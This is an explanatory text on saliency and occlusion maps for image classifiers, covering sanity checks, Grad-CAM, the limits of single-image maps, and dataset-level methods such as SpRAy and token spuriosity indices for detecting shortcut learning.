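A gradient map can look convincing while containing little information about the model. According to Bau, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) showed this by randomly scrambling the weights in a network's top layers, so that it could no longer classify images. The scrambled network's gradient-based maps were nearly indistinguishable from the accurate network's. Phang and colleagues describe the result more narrowly, saying that a number of gradient-based methods failed the test. If a map from one of those methods shows a crisp outline of a dog, a user cannot conclude that the classifier used the dog, because the outline would still be there after the classifier stopped working.

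The test is less decisive if only the top layer is scrambled. Suppose the last layer adds up two internal features, each with a weight of 1. Covering the dog's face reduces the first feature by 5, and covering the carpet reduces the second by 0.1, so the score drops by the same amounts. If the weights are replaced with −0.7 and 0.4, the drops become −3.5 and 0.04. A map of absolute values would still show a bright face and a dark carpet, and it would be correct, because the scrambled model's score does depend mostly on the face. A signed map would show that the face now counts against the class. The criticism is much stronger if a map persists after the whole network is scrambled, because nothing the model learned is left to explain it.

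Passing the test doesn't make a map faithful either. A method that produced a random pattern from the model's weights would pass easily.

Bau names Grad-CAM as one method whose maps do degrade as soon as the layers are scrambled. It uses the feature maps of one convolutional layer, usually near the end of the network. For each feature map $h^k$, it averages the gradient of the class score over all positions to get a weight $\alpha_k$, and then adds up the weighted feature maps:

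$$\text{Grad-CAM}_{ij} = \sum_k \alpha_k\, h^k_{ij}$$

Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward one. Gaya-Morey and colleagues measured its running time at under five seconds per video on two networks. They couldn't use it on a third, a video transformer, because the form of Grad-CAM they applied requires convolutional feature maps. Bau notes that Grad-CAM has no simple theoretical justification and the case for it rests on how well it works in practice.

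Its maps are also coarse. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid for a 224-pixel image, or one value for each 32-pixel square. An occlusion scan with 32-pixel patches and no overlap has the same resolution and takes 49 passes, or half a second at 2017 speeds. For a single image, someone satisfied with that level of detail could therefore measure the drops directly instead of estimating them.

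## What a map of one image does not show

An occlusion map describes only one photograph, even if the user takes the time to measure every patch exactly. This is the third disadvantage on Bau's list. People often generalise from one map anyway. For example, they see a bright spot on a Pomeranian's face and conclude that the model recognises dogs by their faces. That may be true, but one map is only a small part of the evidence needed to show it.

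### Local and global explanations

A local explanation accounts for a model's output on one input. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, such as all photographs of dogs. Fong and Vedaldi define a local explanation as a rule that predicts how the model responds to inputs near one image, such as edited versions of it. One of their broader rules is that a robin classifier outputs "yes" exactly when the picture shows a robin. This rule covers every image, so anyone can measure how often it fails. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues call an explanation global if it is true for most images in a class (*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, 2017).

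Occlusion values are local. If the Pomeranian's face has a value of 0.70, then for this model, photograph, class and fill, covering this patch lowered the score by 0.70. The general claim about dogs needs much more, and one way to write it is

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\phi_{\text{face}(x)} > t\big] \ge q$$

where $D$ is the collection of dog photographs the claim is about, $\text{face}(x)$ is the patch that covers the face in photograph $x$, $t$ is the smallest drop that counts as relying on the face, and $q$ is the share of photographs in which this has to happen. The map doesn't determine any of these.

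A map of one image is also weak evidence about how the model treats other images, because it is a sample of one. If the face mattered to the model in only 10% of dog photographs, a randomly chosen photograph would still have a one in ten chance of producing a map with a bright face. At the usual 95% confidence level, one such map rules out only the possibility that the face matters in fewer than 5% of dog photographs. This calculation assumes that the photograph was chosen at random, but people often pick one because it shows the dog clearly.

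### What the reader has to assume

To conclude from one map that the model recognises dogs by their faces, a reader has to assume that:

- maps of other dog photographs would look similar
- a face has the same effect in those photographs as in this one
- the face matters as a face, and not as an area of orange or a furry texture

Researchers make this kind of inference in published papers. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed papers about networks that learn to play video games from the screen image. In 11 papers, it found 46 claims that used heatmaps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the network had learned, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Sixteen of the 46 relied on maps made by blurring or masking parts of the screen, which is close to occlusion.

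According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), most analyses that use attribution methods to study shortcuts examine images one at a time and include no statistical test across the dataset.

### A dog seen from behind

Suppose the model gives "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.85 for a dog photographed from behind. The face isn't visible, so the model must be using something else, perhaps the tail or the coat. An occlusion map of a front view would not reveal that the model uses the tail if the dog's body hid it, because a scan can only measure what is in the picture.

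*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) demonstrates the problem using an artificial patch that acted as a shortcut in the training data. A Grad-CAM map of a misclassified test image could not reveal the patch, because the image didn't contain it. An occlusion scan would have missed it for the same reason.

The importance of faces to a model can differ between species. In Fong and Vedaldi's masks, eyes stood out far more than feet for tigers but hardly more for bison. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) examines how a model's reliance on shortcuts varies from image to image.

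### The same face with and without a lead

A region can also have different effects in different pictures. Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.90 whenever a dog's face is visible, 0.70 when a lead is visible but the face isn't, and 0.10 when neither is visible.

| What the photograph shows | Original score | Drop when the face is covered | Drop when the lead is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
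| Face and lead | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Face only | 0.90 | 0.80 | no lead to cover |
| Lead only | 0.70 | no face to cover | 0.60 |

The lead has no effect in one photograph and a large effect in another, and the face matters four times as much when there is no lead. Each value is correct for its own picture. Real models can vary this way too. In Schlegel and Hänsch's study of floods, the same fill gave water positive values in some scene types and negative values in others.

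Zeiler and Fergus did find some consistency between images. They randomly chose five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured whether the network's internal features changed in the same directions. Lower scores mean more agreement. In the fifth layer, the eyes and nose scored 0.067 to 0.079, compared with 0.107 for random parts of the dog. By the seventh layer the difference had almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073). This suggests that the fifth layer responds somewhat similarly to different dogs' left eyes. But all five dogs faced the camera, and the test measured internal features instead of the class score.

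Atrey and colleagues tested a similar assumption in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break through a wall of bricks. A map of one frame was bright around a tunnel through the wall, which fitted a popular belief that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. They moved the bricks sideways and kept the tunnel intact. If the belief was right, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel and stayed about as strong. Instead, it faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

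The network may still aim at some tunnels, but the original map was poor evidence that it aims at tunnels in general. Atrey and colleagues conclude that such maps are useful for exploring hypotheses, but that explaining behaviour requires further experiments.

### Shape, colour or texture

Suppose two classifiers each assign the label "Pomeranian" a probability of 0.90 for a photo of one, and in both cases the probability falls to 0.20 when a grey square covers the dog's face. One classifier responds to the arrangement of the eyes and nose, and the other to the orange fur. The square hides both, so the two classifiers can have identical occlusion maps.

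To tell the colour classifier from the shape classifier, the user has to change one property and keep the other. Tinting the face blue without altering its detail would lower the colour classifier's score but not the shape classifier's. Shuffling the pixels inside the patch would do the opposite. A user who saw only the map would probably say "face" for both classifiers, because a person sees a face there.

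Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, distinguish "where" the features a model uses are from "what" they are. A map may show that a model uses an animal's ears, but not whether it responds to pointed ears or to ears with a broad base. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) raises a related problem with cues that overlap in the image, such as a background texture and a colour cast. Both cover the same pixels, so a heatmap does little to separate them.

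### Why averaging the maps doesn't help

Averaging the maps of many dog photographs does not easily overcome the limits of a single map, because occlusion values belong to pixel positions and dogs appear in different places.

Suppose that in each of 100 photographs, covering the dog's face lowers the model's score by 0.70 and covering anything else has no effect. If the faces are spread evenly over 25 positions, each position contains a face in four photographs, so its average value is 4 × 0.70 / 100 = 0.028. The average map is faint and flat, even though every individual map has a bright peak. If most of the faces were near the centre, the average map would peak there, but the peak would partly reflect how people photograph dogs.

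Metrics Lab's *Interpretable Deep Learning Part II*, a blog post on attribution methods, says that averaging maps makes sense for registered images, which researchers have aligned so that they overlap spatially. Brain scans are a natural candidate, but the signs of Alzheimer's disease appear in several regions and vary a lot between patients. A region with a drop of 0.50 in one patient out of ten and no effect in the others has an average drop of 0.05, the same as a region with a drop of 0.05 in every patient. Methods that combine maps therefore need to match up regions or group similar cases.

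### The spoon and the chocolate sauce

In Fong and Vedaldi's photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the optimised mask marked the spoon and not the jar. This example shows how a map of one image can lead to a claim about the training data.

Editing the photograph by hand to compare the two objects was a useful check, because a simple box is unlikely to reproduce a fine pattern that the optimiser may have exploited. But the check used the same photograph, so it confirmed the claim only for that image.

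The claim that ImageNet's "chocolate sauce" training pictures contain more spoons than jars is less well supported. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the pictures but don't report a count, and they present the claim only as one possible explanation.

Even an exact count of spoons and jars in the chocolate-sauce pictures wouldn't show whether the explanation is right, because the classifier has to distinguish chocolate sauce from 999 other classes. The explanation requires spoons to be more common with chocolate sauce than with other classes. Suppose spoons appear in 60% of both chocolate-sauce and soup pictures, while jars appear in 20% of chocolate-sauce pictures and 1% of soup pictures. A spoon then doesn't help distinguish sauce from soup, but a jar multiplies the odds of sauce over soup by 20.

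If the spoon was coated in sauce, hiding it also hid a glossy brown surface, and the model may have been responding to that surface rather than to the spoon. One test would be to add a clean spoon to pictures of other food and check whether the score for "chocolate sauce" rises. Running the model on photographs of the sauce without a spoon would show whether a high score depends on one.

Fong and Vedaldi conclude more broadly that their method helps diagnose correlations that are highly predictive but possibly misleading. That seems right, since few people would have thought to test spoons without the map. Evidence that the model generally relies on spoons would have to come from the further tests.

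### Predicting the model on new images

If maps teach people something general about a model, people who have studied some maps should be better at predicting its output on new images. Colin and colleagues tested this for six methods, including occlusion, with 1,150 online participants, 723 of whom passed the checks for the three main experiments.

Each participant completed three sessions. In each session, they studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output on seven new images. Most groups saw a heatmap with each image they studied, but one group saw no maps. A control group saw maps that marked visually striking areas without using the model. Nobody saw maps during the test, since a map might give away the answer.

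The experiments covered three tasks:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong on half the images shown, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- **Leaves.** The two plant families are hard for non-experts to tell apart, and the shape of the leaf doesn't distinguish them.
- **Foxes.** A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half its predictions were wrong.

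Each score below is the accuracy of people who had seen maps divided by the accuracy of people who had seen none, combined over the three sessions. A score above 1 means the maps helped. SmoothGrad averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image.

| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
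| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Occlusion maps helped people predict the model's answers for the huskies and wolves, and the improvement was statistically significant overall ($p = 0.01$). After five examples, people who had seen the maps were correct 71.0% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. After fifteen examples, the figures were 78.1% and 62.9%. With the leaves, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients produced significant improvements, but occlusion did not. No method helped with the foxes.

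These results fit the distinction between "where" and "what". When a map highlights snow, the viewer can easily name the cue, but highlighting an ear does little to show how two kinds of fox differ. Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps helped less when the regions were more alike. This explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differ in other ways. Scores on the deletion test poorly predicted which maps helped people.

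The success with huskies and wolves is not evidence that people can generalise from one map, because participants saw five to fifteen. The experiments also had about 30 people per group, so they could have missed small benefits.

Kim and colleagues also built a dataset for which they knew approximately what the model relied on, and found that people could not work this out from saliency maps.

Some studies ask people to rate the maps instead. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision, and whether they trusted the classification. The students didn't have to predict anything, so a high rating doesn't show that they had learned how the model behaves. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that ratings can also be unfairly low. If a model uses a shortcut and the map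 correctly highlights it, a viewer who expected to see the object highlighted may rate the map poorly.

### Finding a cue that nobody has mentioned

A shortcut is harder to detect when the user doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the X-rays.

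They built such models for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs by adding a cue (a text tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding the cue to other images changed its prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if each cue did so less than 10% of the time.

They tested the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, but not occlusion. They compared maps using a measure of visual similarity, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the plain gradient's results for the tag:

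| Comparison | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag's location | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, compared with the tag's location | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| The two models' maps of an untagged image, compared with each other | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both the spurious model and the normal model, which ignored the tag. For the dogs, the normal model's maps matched the tag slightly better. A bright tag on one of these maps is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

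Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that maps of untagged images don't reveal the problem. Their similarity scores of 0.32 to 0.42 are not strong evidence for this, because they mean the two models' maps looked fairly different. But the engineer has only one model and no normal version to compare it with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly even when the researchers knew about it.

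They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. They warned one group about possible spurious cues. For the spurious model, the median rating was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among those who saw SmoothGrad maps, with or without the warning. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Only people who were warned and used TCAV, Kim and colleagues' method for testing a concept the user names in advance, rejected the model, with a median of 2.

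*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the cue is unknown, and argues more optimistically that some of these methods may be effective.

Occlusion might give fewer false alarms than the gradient methods, because covering a tag that the model ignores should barely change the score, apart from any missingness bias. Occlusion's good results on Casper and colleagues' planted stickers make this more plausible. But it would have the same difficulty with untagged images, and no single patch can remove a blur across the whole background.

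### When one image is enough

Some users only need to know about one image. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical case in which ten AI doctors diagnose a patient with stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy. It says most people would want someone to point out the cancer in the scan. They would be asking for a local explanation, and an account of how the model treats scans in general wouldn't satisfy them.

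Suppose covering the suspected tumour in a scan barely changes the model's score, but covering a ruler at the edge makes the score drop sharply. The clinician then has good reason to distrust this diagnosis, however the model behaves on other patients' scans. That conclusion still depends on what fills the covered area and on identifying the cue correctly. If the score does depend on the tumour, that gives the clinician some reassurance about this patient's diagnosis but very little about the next patient's.

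One map can also refute a claim about all images. If a vendor says its model never uses the hospital tag, a single scan in which covering the tag lowers the score by 0.60 is a counterexample, provided other fills give a similar drop. A user looking for one should follow Adebayo and colleagues' advice and choose an image that contains the tag, then track the class associated with it. Similarly, Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of the car is evidence against the claim that their classifier always relies on an object's surroundings.

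A value near zero in an occlusion map means that covering the region barely changed the score, but the model may still use that region. If covering a dog's face doesn't change the score, for example, another cue, such as the lead, may have been enough to keep the score high. The result disproves the claim that covering the face always lowers the score, but not the claim that the model uses the face in every photograph.

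## From maps of many images to a claim about the model

Even a thousand maps can't support the claim that a model recognises dogs by their faces unless someone identifies which regions show the same thing in different photographs. The user also needs a sample of photographs and a statistic, but these are routine parts of any experiment, and matching the regions is harder. Researchers have matched them by hand or by using annotations, clustering algorithms or the network's internal features.

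### What a general claim needs

Let $r(x)$ be the matching region in image $x$, such as the patch over the dog's face. For $n$ images, a simple statistic is the share in which covering that region lowers the score by more than some threshold $t$:

$$\hat{q} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : \phi_{r(x_i)} > t\}$$

Suppose the drop exceeds 0.20 in 80 of 100 randomly chosen photographs of dogs. The 95% confidence interval for the share among all such photographs is about 71% to 87%. If all 100 photographs came from one dog show, the result would apply only to photographs like those.

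A comparison region makes the claim more specific. If covering the dog's face lowers the score by 0.30 on average, and covering an equally large part of the back lowers it by 0.25, most of the drop is not specific to the face. The comparison also cancels any missingness bias that affects both regions equally.

The user should also test an idea on different images from the ones that suggested it. Someone who looks through 50 maps will probably notice some pattern, such as bright ears, even if that pattern is a coincidence.

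### Five dogs matched by hand

Zeiler and Fergus themselves matched the regions across five frontal photographs of dogs. They covered the left eye in each photograph, then the right eye, then the nose, and checked how consistently the network's internal features changed. They compared the results with those from covering random parts of the dogs.

Let $h_i$ be the list of feature values at one layer for photograph $i$, and $\tilde{h}_i$ the same list after covering the part. The change is $\epsilon_i = h_i - \tilde{h}_i$, and the measure compares the signs of the changes for every pair of photographs:

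$$\Delta = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\text{sign}(\epsilon_i),\, \text{sign}(\epsilon_j)\big)$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists differ. If covering the left eye changes four features by (+, −, +, 0) in one dog and (+, −, −, 0) in another, the lists differ in one position out of four, a share of 0.25. The formula gives a sum, but the published scores are means and all lie well below 1, so they are presumably shares too. A lower score means more agreement.

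| Covered part | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random parts | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Zeiler and Fergus conclude that layer 5 establishes some correspondence between the same parts of different dogs. They suggest that the difference nearly vanishes in layer 7 because the upper layers serve to tell breeds apart.

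The layer 5 result is clearer for the eyes than for the nose, whose range overlaps the range for random parts. Five photographs make only ten pairs, and each dog appears in four of them, so one unusual photograph could shift the averages a lot.

Position may also explain part of the result. Layer 5 keeps its features in a 6 by 6 grid that follows the layout of the image. The left eye is probably in roughly the same place in most frontal photographs, so covering it would change features in the same part of the grid even if the network had no representation of an eye. Covering random parts would change features in different parts of the grid. Layer 7 has no such grid, which would be consistent with the smaller difference there. Covering the same position in every photograph, regardless of what was there, would have tested this explanation.

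The experiment uses the same grey mask as the single map, although covering random parts partly controls for the mask's effects. It took very few forward passes, because Zeiler and Fergus covered only chosen parts of each image instead of scanning all of it. Human labour limits how many images the experiment can include, because somebody has to find the left eye in every photograph.

### Eyes and feet matched by annotation

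The same approach works for thousands of images if other people have already marked the eyes. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their optimised masks seemed to cover animals' faces more than feet. They tested this on ImageNet photographs in which annotators had marked the visible eyes and feet of vertebrates. They kept the classes with at least ten photographs that had both an eye and a foot marked, which left 3,558 photographs from 76 classes.

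For each marked point, they averaged the mask over a window of 5 by 5 pixels. Their masks record how much of the image remains, from 1 for untouched to 0 for fully blurred, so low values mark the important regions. In all 76 classes, the average was lower at the eyes than at the feet. Fong and Vedaldi also give the ratio of the feet's value to the eyes' value for six groups of animals, with standard errors:

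| Group | Classes | Feet-to-eyes ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Small mammals | 3 | 4.03 ± 0.25 |
| Dogs | 8 | 3.70 ± 0.50 |
| Medium mammals | 14 | 3.49 ± 0.32 |
| Birds | 21 | 3.03 ± 0.04 |
| Large mammals | 23 | 2.53 ± 0.17 |
| Amphibians and reptiles | 7 | 1.96 ± 0.23 |

The groups hide a lot of variation. Tigers had a ratio of 3.82 and bison only 1.07, from 25 and 22 photographs.

A ratio of 4 doesn't mean that the eyes matter four times as much as the feet. Mask values of 0.1 at the eyes and 0.4 at the feet give a ratio of 4, and the mask then blurs both areas heavily. Values of 0.2 and 0.8 give the same ratio, but the mask hardly blurs the feet.

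A result that holds in all 76 classes can't be due to chance, but it could be due to a systematic bias. The search for each mask starts from a circle in the centre, which may favour eyes over feet, since feet are usually near the bottom of a photograph. The fill may also favour eyes, because a heavy blur erases a small, detailed eye but can leave the shape of a thick leg. Fong and Vedaldi could have checked for both biases by repeating the comparison with a different starting mask and a different fill.

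The result is also probably about faces rather than eyes. Each cell of the mask is 8 pixels wide in the full image, so a window of 5 pixels can't separate an eye from the fur around it. The result still supports the original hypothesis, which was about faces.

At 300 steps per mask, the whole set took more than a million optimisation steps. Ordinary occlusion maps with 784 positions each would have needed about 2.8 million forward passes. With annotations, however, a user doesn't need complete maps and could run each photograph once unaltered, once with the eyes covered and once with the feet covered, for 10,674 passes in total. This works only if the user already knows which parts to compare.

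### Grouping the maps by computer

Annotations don't help to find a cue that nobody has thought of. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) instead group similar maps and have a person look at each group. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. They use this method, called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), to find cases where a classifier similarly gets the right answer for the wrong reason.

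The maps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) rather than occlusion. LRP starts with the model's output and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is how much neuron $i$ contributed to it. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and received 2 from one input and 1 from another, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. The pixels' relevance values add up to the original output.

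SpRAy then has three more steps:

1. Shrink all the maps to the same small size.
2. Measure how similar each map is to the others, and use spectral clustering to group them.
3. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues, which indicates how many well-separated groups there are.

The eigenvalues come from a matrix built from the similarities. In the simplest version, each diagonal entry is the sum of one map's similarities to all the others, and every other entry is minus the similarity between two maps. Suppose there are six maps in two groups of three, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between groups. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the jump after the second one indicates two groups. If the similarity between groups rises to 0.1, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.6 and four values of 3.3, so the largest jump is still after the second.

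### The horses and the source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector model, an older type of classifier that summarises small patches of edges and feeds the summary into a linear formula.

Lapuschkin and colleagues report similar average precision on horses for the Fisher vector model (80.45%) and the network (81.60%), although the network was well ahead over all classes (72.12% against 59.99%). But the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a source tag, a line of text crediting the photograph's origin. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

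The researchers then edited the images. Cutting out the tag weakened the Fisher vector model's "horse" prediction considerably but barely affected the network's. Pasting a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's label from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence than the maps, because they show directly that the tag changes the output.

SpRAy sorted the Fisher vector model's horse maps into four groups:

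- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

The team already knew about the tag from individual maps, so this result mainly shows that SpRAy can recover a known cue. The result for the neural network was more impressive, because it revealed a cue that people had missed when they examined the maps for all 20 classes by eye. The network's maps for aeroplanes fell into distinct groups, one of which highlighted the borders of the image. The network required square inputs, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the pixels at the edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue strips, and the network had learned to use them. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

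### What clustering can match

SpRAy compares maps by position. Suppose two shrunken maps each have one bright cell over a dog's face. If the faces are in different places, the maps count as no more alike than if one showed a face and the other a lead. SpRAy was well suited to finding the tag and the padding because they appear in predictable places. Even so, the maps highlighting the tag split into two groups, probably because its position and shape changed with the format of the photograph. SpRAy could miss a cue whose position varies widely from image to image.

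Averaging the maps has a similar weakness. Lapuschkin and colleagues' network recognised some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow, but the average map for ships highlighted the centre of the image.

The groups don't come with names or explanations, so a person still has to look at each one and guess what its members have in common. A well-separated group may also be harmless. Photographs of horses facing left and right could produce two groups even if the model used the head in both.

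A person can compare the eigenvalues for 20 classes, but comparing them for hundreds is impractical. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) proposes ranking the classes by how cleanly a linear boundary can separate their groups, so that people can start with the most suspicious ones. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from January 2026, still lists SpRAy as a way to identify shortcuts.

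LRP needs no fill, but researchers must choose a propagation rule for it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used different rules for the two models. For the Fisher vector model, one rule spread relevance evenly over each small area that the model had summarised, which made that model's maps coarser. Some differences between the two models' maps may therefore come from the rules, which is another reason the edited photographs matter.

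The clustering steps would also work with occlusion maps. But LRP needs one forward and one backward pass per map, whereas an occlusion map with 784 positions needs a forward pass for each position, or about 7.8 million for all of PASCAL VOC. Missingness bias could also create its own groups. If grey squares lower the score whenever they have a sharp edge against blue sky, maps of photographs with similar skies might form a group that reflects the mask more than the model's normal behaviour.

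### Tokens inside and outside the object

Kang and colleagues match regions in a much simpler way, by asking whether they lie inside or outside the labelled box around the object. From each of their token-dropping maps they calculate two ratios, where $z_k$ is the drop in the correct class's probability without token $k$:

$$\text{A-TSI} = \frac{\text{mean of } z_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{mean of } z_k \text{ inside}}, \qquad \text{M-TSI} = \frac{\text{largest } z_k \text{ outside the box}}{\text{largest } z_k \text{ inside}}$$

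Suppose the tokens inside the box have an average drop of 0.010 and a largest drop of 0.05. The tokens outside it have an average drop of 0.002, but one that covers a watermark has a drop of 0.08. The average-based token spuriosity index (A-TSI) is then 0.002/0.010 = 0.2, which suggests that the model mostly uses the object. The maximum-based index (M-TSI) is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, which points to the watermark.

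They applied this to the ImageNet validation set after removing 11,221 images whose boxes covered almost the whole picture. The three models had the same architecture but different training. One learned from labels. DINO first learned from unlabelled images by training one copy of a network to match another, and MAE by reconstructing hidden parts of images. The averages were:

| Images | Ratio | Labels only | DINO | MAE |
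|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,317 that all three models classified correctly | M-TSI | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 12,458 that at least one model got wrong | M-TSI | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 26,317 that all three models classified correctly | A-TSI | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| 12,458 that at least one model got wrong | A-TSI | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.49 |

Kang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on areas outside the object when they make mistakes. M-TSI supports this overall, but A-TSI supports it only for DINO. For the model trained on labels, even M-TSI shows the opposite when objects are large. When the box covered 121 to 160 tokens, M-TSI averaged 0.51 for correctly classified images and 0.39 for misclassified ones.

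M-TSI also tends to be high when the box is small, simply because more tokens lie outside it. If all 196 values were random noise, the largest would fall outside a 20-token box 90% of the time. This probably contributes to the high scores for small objects. Among correctly classified images, the model trained on labels had its highest class averages for "space bar" (4.99), "puck" (3.84) and "ping-pong ball" (3.35).

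The classes still seem worth investigating. Kang and colleagues examined several hundred high-scoring images and found a mixture of causes. In some images, models used watermarks or the people playing a sport. Other images had inconsistent boxes, such as a box around a few rapeseed plants in a whole field. A photograph labelled "space bar" may look almost identical to one labelled "typewriter keyboard", so it is not surprising if a model mistakenly uses the rest of the keyboard. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the box is only a stand-in for the relevant features and that they had no confirmed list of spurious cues to check against.

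Comparing models on the same images is more convincing, because the boxes are the same. DINO has an M-TSI of 0.35, while the model trained on labels has 0.64, which suggests that training affects how much a model uses the surroundings. But the models may also differ in how they respond to missing tokens, and MAE in particular learned from images with parts missing.

Kang and colleagues also report that removing the tokens ranked highest by their maps lowers the probability of the correct class more than removing those ranked highest by Grad-CAM. This test is circular in the same way as the deletion test. For the model trained on labels, removing the top token lowered the probability by an average of only 0.06, possibly because other cues remained, and removing the top 20 lowered it by 0.20.

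Dropping tokens avoids choosing a fill, but the tile size is still fixed at 16 pixels. Each map takes 197 passes, so mapping all 38,775 images with three models takes about 23 million.

### Concepts from the network's own features

A network's internal features could be used to match regions across images without relying on position or labelled boxes. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023), in *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, group the feature maps in a network's last convolutional layer into "concepts", then use occlusion to find out what each concept responds to.

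To form the groups, they cut each image into patches and run each patch through the network separately. For every feature map, they record the positions in the original image of the patches that activate it most strongly. Feature maps that respond to the same places in most images go into the same group. With 512 photographs of cats and dogs, this gave 9 groups for a VGG16 and 11 for a ResNet-18.

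To see what a group responds to, they switch off all the other feature maps and cover a quarter of the image with zeros. Instead of using the drop in the score, they rank the image's class score among those of other images and count how many places it moves:

$$\text{importance of } p = |\text{rank before covering } p - \text{rank after}|$$

Suppose five dog photographs have "dog" scores of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2. If covering a patch lowers the second photograph's score from 7 to 3, the photograph falls from second place to fourth, and the patch gets a value of 2. If the score falls only to 6.1, the photograph stays in second place and the patch gets a value of 0. But if the set had many more photographs with scores between 6.1 and 7, the same fall could move it dozens of places. The map of one image therefore depends on the other images in the set as well as on the mask.

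The method keeps the quarters with the highest values, divides them into smaller patches and repeats. For a 224-pixel image and a smallest patch of 14 pixels, this takes between 16 and 340 covered images per concept, depending on how many patches it keeps. Like other coarse-to-fine scans, it can miss a small cue that has little effect on the values of the first, large patches.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues tested whether a concept highlights the same thing in different images, using photographs of warblers and sparrows with 15 labelled body parts. For each concept, they found the centre of the highlighted area in 100 images and recorded the nearest part. These are the averages over all concepts, with LIME for comparison:

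| Network and method | Centre fell on the background | Centre was nearest to one of the two most common parts |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, LIME | 33% | 20% |
| VGG16, concept occlusion | 25% | 21% |
| ResNet-18, LIME | 39% | 15% |
| ResNet-18, concept occlusion | 26% | 19% |

The new method highlighted the background less often, but the concepts were far from consistent. For VGG16, 75% of the centres fell on the bird, but the two most common of the 15 parts accounted for only 21% of the images, compared with the 10% expected if those centres were spread evenly. A user couldn't safely call one of these groups "the beak" and use it to match beaks across photographs. The results on cats and dogs looked better, but there were only ten images per group. One VGG16 group highlighted the muzzle in 70% of its images.

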